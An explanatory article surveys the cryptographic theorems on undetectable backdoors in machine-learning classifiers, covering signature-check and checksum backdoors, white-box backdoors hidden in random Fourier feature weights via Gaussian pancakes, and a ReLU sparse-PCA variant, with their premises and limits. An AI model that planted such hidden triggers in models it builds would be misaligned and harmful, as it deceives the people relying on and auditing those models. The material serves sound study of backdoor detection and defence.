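# Which assumptions make planted backdoors undetectable: premises of the cryptographic impossibility theorems

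## What does it mean to say that a planted backdoor cannot be detected?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden change that lets the holder of a secret, called the backdoor key, alter the model's output on chosen inputs, while the model behaves normally on all others. An input that activates the change is called a trigger. In a 2017 experiment described by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, a traffic-sign detector mistook stop signs with a note stuck on them for speed-limit signs. Over years of such experiments, attacks and defences improved in turn, mostly without proofs for either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, used cryptography to prove that a trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will reveal, provided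 that certain computational problems are hard. Later theorems reach different conclusions, largely because they start from different premises.

The 2022 paper begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier, a model that reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank tests the model on held-back data and finds it as accurate as promised. The bank does not know that the company built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount, secures an approval. The company can sell that change to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service.

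An accuracy test measures average behaviour on typical applications, among which triggers are very rare. If triggers make up a share p of the applications that reach the bank, then k randomly chosen test cases include one with probability at most k × p. Suppose a trigger must match a secret pattern of 100 bits, which ordinary applications match only by chance. A test on a million cases would then include a trigger with probability below 10⁻²⁴. Making small random changes to the test cases doesn't help, because it amounts to guessing the same 100 bits. But the bank can also design its queries, inspect the file of weights, or run any analysis software, including software not yet written, and a claim of undetectability has to cover all of these methods.

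### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Goldwasser and colleagues state the claim with three algorithms. Train is the honest training procedure: it receives labelled examples from some data distribution and returns a classifier h, whose output is +1 or −1. Backdoor receives the same examples and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key. Activate takes an ordinary input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ such that

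‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The number γ limits how much the altered input may differ from the original. In the bank example, it limits how much of an application the company has to change. All three algorithms also depend on a security parameter n. The guarantees describe what happens as n grows, and the inputs, models and keys may grow with it. For models that output a number between −1 and +1, Activate also takes a target value and must bring the output close to it.

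This definition does not require the backdoor to be hidden. A network with an undisguised extra line of code ("if the secret pattern is present, approve") would satisfy it. Undetectability is a further condition that compares Backdoor with Train. Training involves chance, in the sampling of examples and often in the initial weights, so Train's output follows a probability distribution over classifiers. Backdoor's output follows another. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to Train if, for every data distribution, no efficient algorithm that receives one classifier can tell whether Train or Backdoor produced it.

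So undetectability is a relation between two distributions and makes no sense for a single model. Given any two fixed models that differ somewhere, a short program can tell them apart by storing one input on which they disagree and trying it. The planter's random choice of key defeats the detector, because no program written in advance can contain that key. The same list of weights may even be a possible output of both procedures. In that case the difference is whether somebody chose the random numbers that produced the model so as to end up with a key.

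A backdoored model must share every property of honest models that an efficient test can measure. If Train yields accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise measuring accuracy would detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues use this indistinguishability to derive a result about adversarial examples, which are inputs that a slight alteration causes a model to misclassify. Suppose a training procedure guarantees classifiers without adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor with respect to that procedure, there are classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example and which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from the robust ones. No efficient algorithm can then certify that a classifier from an untrusted source is robust.

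An undetectability theorem is informative only to the extent that its honest training procedure, Train, is one that people would actually use, or at least accept as clean. If any procedure could serve as Train, someone could choose Backdoor itself with the key thrown away, and the two distributions would be identical.

### Efficient tests, small advantages and hard problems

"Efficient" has a technical meaning here, which is probabilistic polynomial time. The algorithm may toss coins, and it must stop within nᶜ steps for some constant c. If A is such an algorithm and outputs 1 for "backdoored", its advantage is

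| Pr(A outputs 1 on a model from Backdoor) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a model from Train) |.

An algorithm that ignores the model has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient algorithm has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not.

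*Mathematical Foundations*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides (Garg, 2026), notes that without these two concessions cryptography has to fall back on schemes such as the one-time pad, whose keys are as long as the messages. A scheme with an n-bit secret cannot rule out an adversary's success entirely, because a blind guess is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The two concessions are also compatible, because an efficient algorithm has time for only polynomially many attempts, and polynomially many negligible chances still add up to a negligible one. However, the guarantee is asymptotic. It permits any behaviour for finitely many values of n, so the bank cannot work out from it alone how many hours of computing would expose a backdoor in a model of a given size.

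Such a guarantee usually rests on a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but any efficient algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible probability of finding an input with that same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from their product appears to be difficult. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Garg (2026) points out in *One-Way Functions* that a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. It would show that P and NP are different, as most people expect. Cryptographers therefore start from hardness assumptions, which are statements that no efficient algorithm solves a particular problem, and prove everything else relative to them.

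The proofs work by reduction, which means showing that anyone who could break the new construction could also solve the problem assumed to be hard. Garg gives an example that starts with a one-way function g on n-bit strings. A new function f splits a 2n-bit input into halves x₁ and x₂, discards x₂, and outputs n zeros followed by g(x₁). If an efficient algorithm A could invert f with more than negligible probability, someone could invert g on a value y by writing n zeros in front of y, running A on the result and keeping the first half of its answer. Whenever A succeeds, g maps that half to y. This procedure is efficient and succeeds as often as A does, which contradicts the assumption that g is one-way, so f must be one-way too. Intuition is a poor substitute for such a proof. For example, although f is one-way, applying it twice gives the same string for every input, which makes the combined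 function trivial to invert.

In a theorem about undetectable backdoors, the reduction converts a hypothetical detector A into an algorithm for the hard problem. The conclusion depends on that problem being hard, but the conversion is a real procedure that would work even if it weren't. In October 2026, for example, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hypotheses in complexity theory with an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered. One hypothesis held that deciding whether three of n numbers sum to zero takes essentially n² steps; the new algorithm needs about n^1.9992. Reductions that researchers had built to show that other problems were hard now extended the speed-up to many of them. The backdoor theorems use different problems, and a speed-up this small would not worry a cryptographer, but their reductions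 can likewise convert an algorithm for one task into an algorithm for another.

### What the detector sees and how much it can compute

A detector with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access receives the full description of the model, including every weight. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates black-box access with a customer that has no machine-learning experts, leaves the design to the trainer and only tries out the finished model. Its white-box customer knows which architecture and training procedure it wants, lacks only the computers, and inspects the finished weights closely. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since anybody who has the weights can also run the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker form, statistic-access undetectability, in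 which the detector receives only averages over the data, such as the error rate, which is all the bank learned from its accuracy test.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a detector with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest advantage any test can achieve in telling them apart, however long it runs. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, plant backdoors for which this distance is small even when the detector reads every weight. If the distance is ε and a model is equally likely to be honestly trained or backdoored, the best possible detector is right with probability ½ + ε/2, which is 51 per cent for ε = 0.02.

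The statistical undetectability that Bogdanov and colleagues achieve is in one respect weaker than computational undetectability. Their statistical distance shrinks roughly like the square root of m/n, where the first layer of the network compresses n input values into m, and this can be small without being negligible in the technical sense. An advantage of 0.02 is of little use to a bank with one model to examine. But an auditor with a hundred independently trained models from the same company might be able to combine these advantages into a fairly confident verdict, which a negligible advantage would never allow.

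### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

In the definitions so far, a detector receives a model and decides whether it came from Train or from Backdoor. Much of the confusion about these theorems comes from applying them to other questions.

Finding a trigger, an input that sets off the backdoor, is a separate task from detecting the backdoor, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The black-box construction of 2022 adds a check for a digital signature to the model. Someone reading the code may well notice the check and still be unable to forge a signature that passes it. Conversely, Bogdanov and colleagues observe that for one of the white-box constructions of 2022, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides. This does not expose the backdoor, because the same search must work about equally well on honest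 models; otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. In their own construction, exhaustive search with unlimited computation would find the trigger but would not show whether anyone had planted it.

In a variant of this task, someone has already seen the backdoor in use. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones. The company in the bank example would want this property, because otherwise a single customer of its profile-cleaning service could start a competing one.

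A third task is to decide whether a given input is a trigger. The defender has more information here, because it can examine the input as well as the model. A bank faces this task each time it receives an application. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, chose to study this task because the 2022 theorems rule out detecting a backdoor from the model alone. They model it as a game with a randomly chosen trigger.

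The last task, removing a backdoor's effect, does not require deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, an analogy they credit to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Washing removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm when there are none. Similarly, a bank might wrap its classifier in a procedure that gives essentially the same answers whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Success would not contradict the impossibility of detection, because the bank would never learn whether the model it bought had a backdoor.

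### The premises to look for

A theorem about any of these tasks holds under conditions that a one-line summary tends to drop. Seven of them recur.

- The detector's access. Besides queries and weights, the detector may or may not see the training data and the random numbers used in training. For their white-box constructions Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022 allowed it both.

- The detector's computing power, together with the advantage that still counts as failure. Some theorems limit the detector to polynomial time and others do not limit it at all. The tolerated advantage may be negligible, or merely tend to zero, or be some stated ε.

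- The honest training procedure. For a model that somebody has already trained there is no obvious distribution to compare with, so one has to be made up. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) constructs it by adding carefully scaled random noise to the weights of one benign model. Whether a bank would regard such a noisy copy as the thing it ordered is a fair question to put to the theorem.

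- What the planter controls. In their lecture notes Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, list the training data, the randomness, the training algorithm and the finished model. These are very different powers. The company in the bank example could have all of them, whereas Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a planter whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

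- Who picks the trigger. In the bank example the key holder can start from any application. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the data distribution and leave the trigger to chance. Goldwasser and colleagues in 2024 did the reverse, with a distribution set by nature and an input chosen by the attacker.

- The class of functions. One theorem applies to every classifier, another to networks with a single hidden layer, another to deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed. For theorems about defence the class matters in a further way, because a defender who knows that the true function is simple can use that knowledge. A negative result for a class as broad as all polynomial-size circuits means that no single defence handles the whole class, and it leaves open how defence fares on a narrower one.

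- The problem assumed hard. The existence of one-way functions is about the least that cryptography can assume. Other theorems need a specific problem to be hard, often one about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. All such assumptions are provisional: in December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards.

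## Does hiding a backdoor from someone who can only query the model need cryptography?

A simple construction in the 2022 paper hides a backdoor from queries without any unproved assumption. Computational hardness becomes necessary when the planter wants to stop even a reader of the code from using the backdoor. Most summaries tie the black-box result to cryptography. Bogdanov and colleagues correctly write that one-way functions are enough to obtain it, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) correctly attributes it to digital signatures, but neither is needed to hide a backdoor from queries alone.

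### A checksum that works like a password

Goldwasser and colleagues present the simpler construction as a warm-up. The planter starts with a finished neural network N whose input x has d coordinates. The planter divides the coordinates into n groups of nearly equal size, where n is much smaller than d, and draws a secret string v of n random bits. A group's parity is 1 if an odd number of its coordinates are non-negative and 0 otherwise. The n parities of an input form a string p(x), and the checksum holds when p(x) = v.

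The planter then combines N with a circuit that computes the checksum and a switch to form a larger network N′. N′ outputs N(x) if the checksum fails and the sign of one designated coordinate if it holds. Threshold units, the simplest artificial neurons, can implement any Boolean circuit, so the checksum circuit and the switch can be built from ordinary neural network components.

A fixed input passes the checksum with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of v, because each of the n parities matches its secret bit with probability ½. But anyone who knows v can make any input pass. They set the sign of the designated coordinate to the answer they want, then flip the sign of one other coordinate in each group whose parity is wrong. For example, with three groups, v = 101 and an input whose parities are 001, one flip in the first group is enough. At most n + 1 signs change, and no coordinate changes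 in magnitude.

For any fixed input, a random v triggers the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A particular v can trigger it on a much larger share of ordinary inputs, because real data can be very uneven. If all coordinates are non-negative, as raw pixel brightnesses are, then every ordinary input has the same parity string, and one choice of v would trigger the backdoor on all of them. The probability of picking that v at random is 2⁻ⁿ. Averaged over v, the share of ordinary inputs whose answer changes is at most 2⁻ⁿ for any data distribution, so N′ is almost certainly as accurate as N.

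### Counting queries

Goldwasser and colleagues name two defects of the checksum. Anyone who looks at the network's structure can see the checksum, and outsiders can learn to make their own triggers. Neither defect helps a detector that can only submit queries. Undetectability against such a detector follows from the 2⁻ⁿ lemma by a union bound, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities.

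Suppose a detector makes at most q queries, and run it first against the original network N. Its queries may depend on earlier answers and on coin tosses, but they cannot depend on v, which plays no part in N. Each query therefore matches v with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the chance that any of them does is at most q × 2⁻ⁿ. Now run the same detector with the same coin tosses against N′. Until some query matches v, N′ gives exactly the answers that N gave, so the detector goes on to ask exactly the same questions. The two runs can end differently only if a query matched, and so

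advantage ≤ q × 2⁻ⁿ.

For n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion queries, the bound on the detector's advantage is 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Making that many queries would take almost two weeks at a million per second. The detector would need more than 10³⁶ queries to reach an advantage of one in a hundred.

The bound holds whatever the detector computes between queries, even if it can factor any number, invert any function and keep a complete copy of N for comparison. The backdoor would therefore remain hidden from queries even if P equaled NP and no one-way function existed. For a polynomial-time detector the bound is negligible, as black-box undetectability requires. The argument does depend on limiting the number of queries, because a detector that makes 2ⁿ of them, one for each possible parity string, is certain to set off the backdoor.

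### From a password to a signature

The checksum network contains v in plain form, so anyone who reads the code can use the backdoor. Someone who knows how the planter grouped the coordinates can also recover v from a single triggered input by computing its parities. If the grouping is secret, someone with enough triggered inputs can recover it using linear algebra.

To protect v from someone who reads the code, the planter could use the method that protects stored passwords. Instead of v, the network would store f(v) for a one-way function f and compare it with f(p(x)). A reader would then have to invert f to find an input that passes. But the first customer of the "profile-cleaning" service would still receive a working parity string and could reuse it on any other application. To prevent this, each application needs its own mark that only the planter can make.

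A digital signature provides such a mark. A signature scheme consists of three efficient algorithms. Gen produces a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, Sign uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message, and Verify uses vk to check whether σ is valid for that message. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient adversary that knows vk and can request signatures on messages of its choice has at most a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it did not receive. A new signature on an already signed message also counts as a forgery. Naor, Yung and Rompel showed around 1990 that any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme.

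In the signature version of the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input of d bits as three parts, x = (w, y, σ). The last part has n bits, the length of a signature, y is a single bit, and w is everything else. Given any model h, the planter generates a pair of keys and delivers the model h̃ with

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

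The signing key sk is the backdoor key. Activate forces the decision encoded by y on an application by signing (w, y) and writing y and the signature into their places. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which is a Euclidean distance of at most √(n + 1). Because the signature covers w, pasting it into another customer's application does not trigger the backdoor.

The security proof is a reduction. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find, with more than negligible probability, an input on which h̃ and h differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so a forger who knows only vk could build h̃ from h and vk, run the algorithm on it, and copy the signature from the result. This would contradict unforgeability. The forger gives the algorithm the complete model, so even someone who reads the code cannot find such an input. A detector limited to queries can notice a difference only by hitting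 one, so it fails as well.

For this stronger guarantee, one-way functions are necessary as well as sufficient. The paper omits the converse, but its proof is short. With the original model h fixed, planting the backdoor is a function from the planter's random numbers to the finished model h̃. Anyone who could invert this function efficiently would obtain random numbers that produce the same h̃, and with them a working key. So if the key lets its holder find inputs on which the two models differ, and no efficient reader of the code can find one, the function must be one-way.

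### Why a reader can still see that something is there

However, the signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because the model contains a verification routine and a public key that honest training does not produce. A detector that knows the planter's method, but not its keys, can look for the routine and will have an advantage close to 1. As Vaikuntanathan and colleagues remark in their lecture notes, someone with the weights can inspect the verification circuit directly. The bank can also detect triggers by running the routine on each incoming application.

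Goldwasser and colleagues made some progress towards disguising the signature check. In an appendix, they take a lattice-based signature scheme, which verifies signatures by checking a list of equations between integers modulo q, and write the verification as a four-layer network. One layer multiplies message bits by signature bits. The next forms weighted sums and applies a sine function, which suits arithmetic modulo q because sin(πz/q) is zero exactly when q divides z. The remaining layers test whether each result is close enough to zero and whether all the tests succeeded. The result looks more like a trained network than a bolted-on program does, but they could not prove that it is indistinguishable from a trained network. Their white-box constructions instead hide the secret in the random initial weights.

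### Seeing triggers without learning to make them

The definition of non-replicability has to allow for adversarial examples that anybody can find, because a model may have these and no backdoor can rule them out. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two attackers who both receive the model h̃. Only one of them may also submit polynomially many inputs of its choice to Activate and keep the triggered versions. Each attacker tries to produce two inputs, at most γ apart, that h̃ classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker with access to Activate, there is an efficient attacker without it that succeeds as often, up to a negligible difference. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use a simpler version in which nobody without the key can find such a pair, so a model with easily found adversarial examples fails it whatever the planter does.

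An attacker could cheat by submitting a triggered input it had received, paired with an ordinary neighbour. To prevent this, the 2022 definition requires the second input of the pair to be new. This requirement is slightly too weak, because the attacker can list the received input first and the ordinary one second. Requiring both inputs to be new fixes the definition, and the proof then works as follows.

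Let A be an attacker with access to Activate. An attacker B without that access can generate its own key pair (sk′, vk′), replace vk with vk′ in its copy of the model, and run A on the altered copy. B uses sk′ to supply every triggered input that A requests. The altered copy and these inputs have the same distribution as in a real attack, so A succeeds equally often. Except with negligible probability, neither input in the pair that A outputs contains a valid signature under vk′ or vk, because either would be a forgery. The altered copy and the real h̃ therefore both classify the two inputs as the original h does. A pair that works against the altered copy thus also works against h̃, and B finds it without seeing any real triggered inputs.

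The proof relies on strong unforgeability, which also prevents an attacker from turning one valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. Without this property, a customer could convert a triggered application they had bought into a new one. For a model h without adversarial examples, the proof implies that every input to h̃ has a triggered input nearby, but even a customer who has bought a thousand triggered inputs cannot make another.

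This definition gives the attacker the whole model. If outsiders can only query the model, the planter can replace the public-key signature with a message authentication code, which uses the same secret key to create and check tags. If the number of triggers is fixed in advance, such codes exist without a hardness assumption, although their keys grow with that number.

### Every training procedure, if the input has room

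The signature theorem applies to every training procedure. The planter runs the honest procedure and attaches the signature check to the resulting model, h, so it does not need the training data or an understanding of how h works. The theorem does place conditions on the input, which get less attention.

The input must have room for a signature in places where arbitrary values are acceptable. In the bank example, the last two digits of a loan amount allow only a hundred combinations, less than seven bits, and the bank could try them all. A 512-bit signature needs about 155 freely chosen decimal digits. A short form with a name, an age and an income does not have that much room, but an image or a long document may. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tried the construction on images. At one bit per colour value, a 512-bit signature from the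 common scheme Ed25519 fits into a picture from the CIFAR-10 collection, which has 3,072 such values. A signature from Dilithium2, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, takes about 19,000 bits and needs a larger picture. The theorem works with any secure signature scheme, so a planter can replace one that cryptanalysts have broken, but the new scheme's signatures may not fit into the input.

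The change to the input must also go unnoticed. Goldwasser and colleagues measure the change by distance, which is small when the input is long. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues compare it with the adversarial examples that geometry makes unavoidable. If a classifier errs on one per cent of uniformly random d-bit strings, nearly every string lies within a constant multiple of √d bit flips of an error. A backdoor can work with d^ε flips for any fixed ε > 0. This comparison applies to large d, and a CIFAR-10 picture has only 24,576 bits, whose square root is about 157, so a 512-bit signature is not obviously the smaller change there. Whether a person or a program would notice the change is a separate question that depends on what the altered bits represent.

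The signature must also reach the model intact. Ngo and colleagues found that misplacing it by even one pixel kept the backdoor from activating, so a service that resizes or compresses its inputs would unintentionally disable this version. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes can make a trigger less fragile, but the redundancy takes up more space in the input.

Finally, the definition of black-box access covers the model's outputs but not how long they take. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, extracting and checking a Dilithium2 signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest network needed to classify an image. The check has to run on every input, so a customer who times the responses could have grounds for suspicion. Faster code would shorten the delay, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would disappear.

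### Signatures that protect a classifier

Three years before the backdoor paper, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) used signatures for the opposite purpose, to defend a classifier, in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They start with a classifier h that has error rate α and is vulnerable to small changes in its input. In their modified task, every legitimate input x comes with a signature on x and the matching verification key. The new classifier checks the signature, outputs h(x) if it is valid, and otherwise rejects the input as tampered with. To avoid rejection, an attacker who alters x must forge a signature on the altered version.

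Each example has its own key pair, so the learner needs no information beyond the examples. An attacker could then substitute its own key, so Garg and colleagues encode the verification key with an error-correcting code. Replacing the key then requires changing more bits than the attacker is allowed to. They prove that efficient attackers cause errors with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power can find a signature by exhaustive search and succeeds about as often as it would against the unprotected h.

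The protected classifier rejects any input without a valid signature, whereas the backdoored model works normally on unsigned inputs and gives the planter's answer when an input has a valid signature. Both have adversarial examples that no efficient outsider can find. The protective version is harder to deploy, because someone trustworthy has to sign each legitimate input, and nobody signs the images from a car's camera. A planter needs only control over the finished model. Ngo and colleagues also use the backdoor itself for protection, as a watermark with which a model's owner can prove ownership.

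Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If a classifier is noticeably more robust against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, on data that can be sampled efficiently, then one can efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm finds it. They leave open whether one-way functions also follow, because whoever generates such a formula need not know its solution. A planter, by contrast, generates the model and the key together, so the argument about inverting the planter's random numbers does yield a one-way function.

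## What hides a backdoor from someone who can read every weight?

A signature check stands out among the weights. To stay hidden, a backdoor has to use something that honest models also contain. Many training procedures begin by filling a network with random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues hide their white-box backdoors in these numbers. The planter replaces the usual random numbers with others that have a secret regularity, then runs the rest of the training honestly. If no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of random numbers apart, none can tell the backdoored model from an honest one.

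### A classifier with a random first layer

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. Their procedure turns an input x with d coordinates into m numbers called features:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is an inner product: multiply the matching coordinates of gᵢ and x and add up the results. Each gᵢ is a list of d independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves all of these as they are. It only chooses the output weights w₁, …, wₘ, and the classifier is

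h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

The sum inside the brackets is the score of x. This is a neural network with one hidden layer of cosine units, and any method for training a linear classifier can set the output weights.

The features work because they preserve similarity. For two inputs x and y, the average of 2φᵢ(x)φᵢ(y) over many features approximates exp(−2π²‖x − y‖²), which is 1 when the inputs coincide and below 0.01 when they are half a unit apart. m must be somewhat larger than d for the approximation to be reliable.

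### A key that flips every feature

The planter picks a secret vector s, the backdoor key, and draws every gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. The key holder activates the backdoor on an input x by adding s to x.

Take a feature for which ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ = 3.5, and write t for ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ. After the addition the feature equals

cos(2π(t + 3.5)) = cos(2πt + 7π) = −cos(2πt),

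because shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign. With t = 0.1, for example, the feature goes from 0.81 to −0.81. Other features have other half-integers, but every half-integer produces an odd multiple of π. So all m features change sign together, the score changes sign with them, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The network does not contain a step that checks for a trigger. It performs the same arithmetic on every input.

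If whole numbers replaced the half-integers, adding s would leave every feature unchanged. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues present this variant in their lecture notes. It instead lets the key holder produce pairs of very different inputs that the model maps to the same output.

In practice the inner products are only close to half-integers. If each one is within τ of a half-integer, each feature differs from its exact opposite by at most 2πτ. The vector of output weights has length 1, so these errors can shift the score by at most 2πτ√m. The answer flips whenever the original score is further from zero than that. The planter can make τ smaller than any fixed power of 1/d, but this requires a stronger assumption about noise. The remaining question is whether vectors with this regularity can be distinguished from ordinary Gaussian ones.

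### Gaussian pancakes

Each gᵢ is a point in d-dimensional space. Honest points form a round cloud, while planted ones lie in parallel layers, because points with the same inner product with s form a flat sheet perpendicular to s. Bruna and colleagues call these layers "Gaussian pancakes" in *Continuous LWE* (2020) because they are very thin in the secret direction s and have the normal width in every other direction.

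Neighbouring layers are 1/‖s‖ apart. If s has length 20, the spacing is 0.05, and about 120 layers fit between −3 and 3, where nearly all Gaussian values lie. Projecting the points onto the direction of s reveals stripes. In most other directions the stripes blur into a bell curve, and a space with many dimensions has too many directions to try. The averages and variances barely differ from those of a round cloud, so searching for a direction of unusual variance does not work as a defence.

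The formal problem behind this is continuous learning with errors (CLWE). A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and z is a number between 0 and 1. It must decide whether the z values are random and unrelated to the y vectors, or whether each z is ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little Gaussian noise, with the whole-number part removed, for some secret vector s. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for hard lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without the quantum step.

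Keeping only the vectors y whose z is close to ½ turns CLWE pairs into pancakes. In the second case, the remaining vectors have inner products with s close to a half-integer. In the first case, they are ordinary Gaussian vectors, because z was independent of y. Anyone who can tell pancakes from ordinary Gaussian vectors can therefore solve CLWE.

The key cannot be short, because a short key puts the layers far apart and makes them easier to detect. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) describes a known test whose running time has an exponent that grows only with the square of the key's length. The hardness result that Goldwasser and colleagues use needs a key of length at least 2√d in d dimensions. For an input with a million coordinates, this would mean a key of length 2,000. If those coordinates are standard Gaussian values,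 the input's length is only about 1,000, so the change, which is meant to be small, would be twice as long as the input.

The construction avoids this by making the key sparse. The planter generates pancake vectors in only k = d^(1/c) dimensions, for some constant c, writes their entries into k secret positions of gᵢ, and fills the other positions with independent Gaussian values. The key then changes k coordinates and has length 2√k. With d = 10⁶ and c = 3, it changes 100 coordinates and has length 20.

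Whether this change is small depends on the measure. It has a fiftieth of the input's Euclidean length and affects one coordinate in ten thousand, but each of the 100 affected coordinates moves by about 2, which is more than the typical size of a Gaussian coordinate. A larger c would reduce the number of changed coordinates further, but it would also weaken the protection of the planter's secret, which rests on a CLWE problem in k dimensions (here 100) rather than a million. The asymptotic theorem does not show this drawback.

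### Turning a detector into a CLWE solver

The proof of undetectability is a reduction of the kind described earlier. Suppose an efficient detector A can tell backdoored networks from honest ones with non-negligible advantage. Someone with a supply of CLWE pairs can then use A as follows.

1. Keep the vectors y whose z is close to ½, until there are m of them.
2. Choose k random positions among the d coordinates, the same ones for all m vectors. Write the entries of each vector there and fill the rest with fresh Gaussian values.
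3. Draw the numbers bᵢ, compute the features of the training examples, and train the output weights in the usual way.
4. Give the finished network to A and repeat its verdict.

If the z values are random, this procedure is exactly the honest training procedure. If they come from a secret s, it produces the network a planter would have delivered. Any advantage A has at detecting backdoors therefore gives an advantage at solving CLWE.

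Whoever runs these steps doesn't need to know the key s, which is used only to activate the backdoor. That person does know the training data, the numbers bᵢ and any coin tosses made while training the output weights, and can pass all of them to A without invalidating the proof. The theorem can therefore let the detector see all of this as well as the weights. The proof uses the method for training the output weights only by running it, so any efficient method will do, including one designed to produce certifiably robust linear classifiers. The data can follow any distribution.

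### One triggered input gives the key away

In this construction, unlike the black-box one, someone who buys a triggered input can make new ones. Activation adds the same vector s to every input, so a customer who has both the original application and the altered one can subtract them to find s. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor is highly replicable.

The customer could also prove the fraud, because anyone who knows s can compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every i and see that all the results lie close to half-integers. With 1,000 features and a tolerance of 0.001, honest Gaussian vectors would show this pattern with probability of about 0.002¹⁰⁰⁰. The backdoor is undetectable only while the key is secret, and every use risks exposing the key. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* points out that if the bank keeps its past applications, they could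 also reveal the backdoor, because the same offset may recur across many otherwise unrelated ones. The definition of undetectability doesn't account for this, since it gives the detector the model but no record of its use.

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be white-box undetectable and non-replicable at once.

### A second version with ReLU units

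The appendix of the 2022 paper applies the same idea to a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again random, and the honest training procedure fits only a threshold to the data. The resulting network averages max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩) over all m units and returns +1 if the average exceeds that threshold.

The planter picks a secret direction ν of length 1 with fewer than about √d non-zero coordinates, then draws vectors gᵢ whose variance is slightly higher along ν (1 + θ) than in perpendicular directions (1). Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones is the sparse PCA problem, named after principal component analysis, a standard method for finding directions of high variance. Its assumed hardness is based on that of planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points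 in a random network. The number of units has to stay roughly proportional to d, because a larger sample of vectors would make the extra variance easier to detect.

To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds λν to the input for some number λ. This spreads out the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, which raises the average after the ReLU because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. For Gaussian values with standard deviation σ, that average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An ordinary input of length 1 has σ = 1 and scores about 0.4. With θ = 0.5 and λ = 4, a triggered input has σ² = 1 + 16 × 1.5 = 25, so it scores about 2 and passes any sensible threshold. The backdoor can turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

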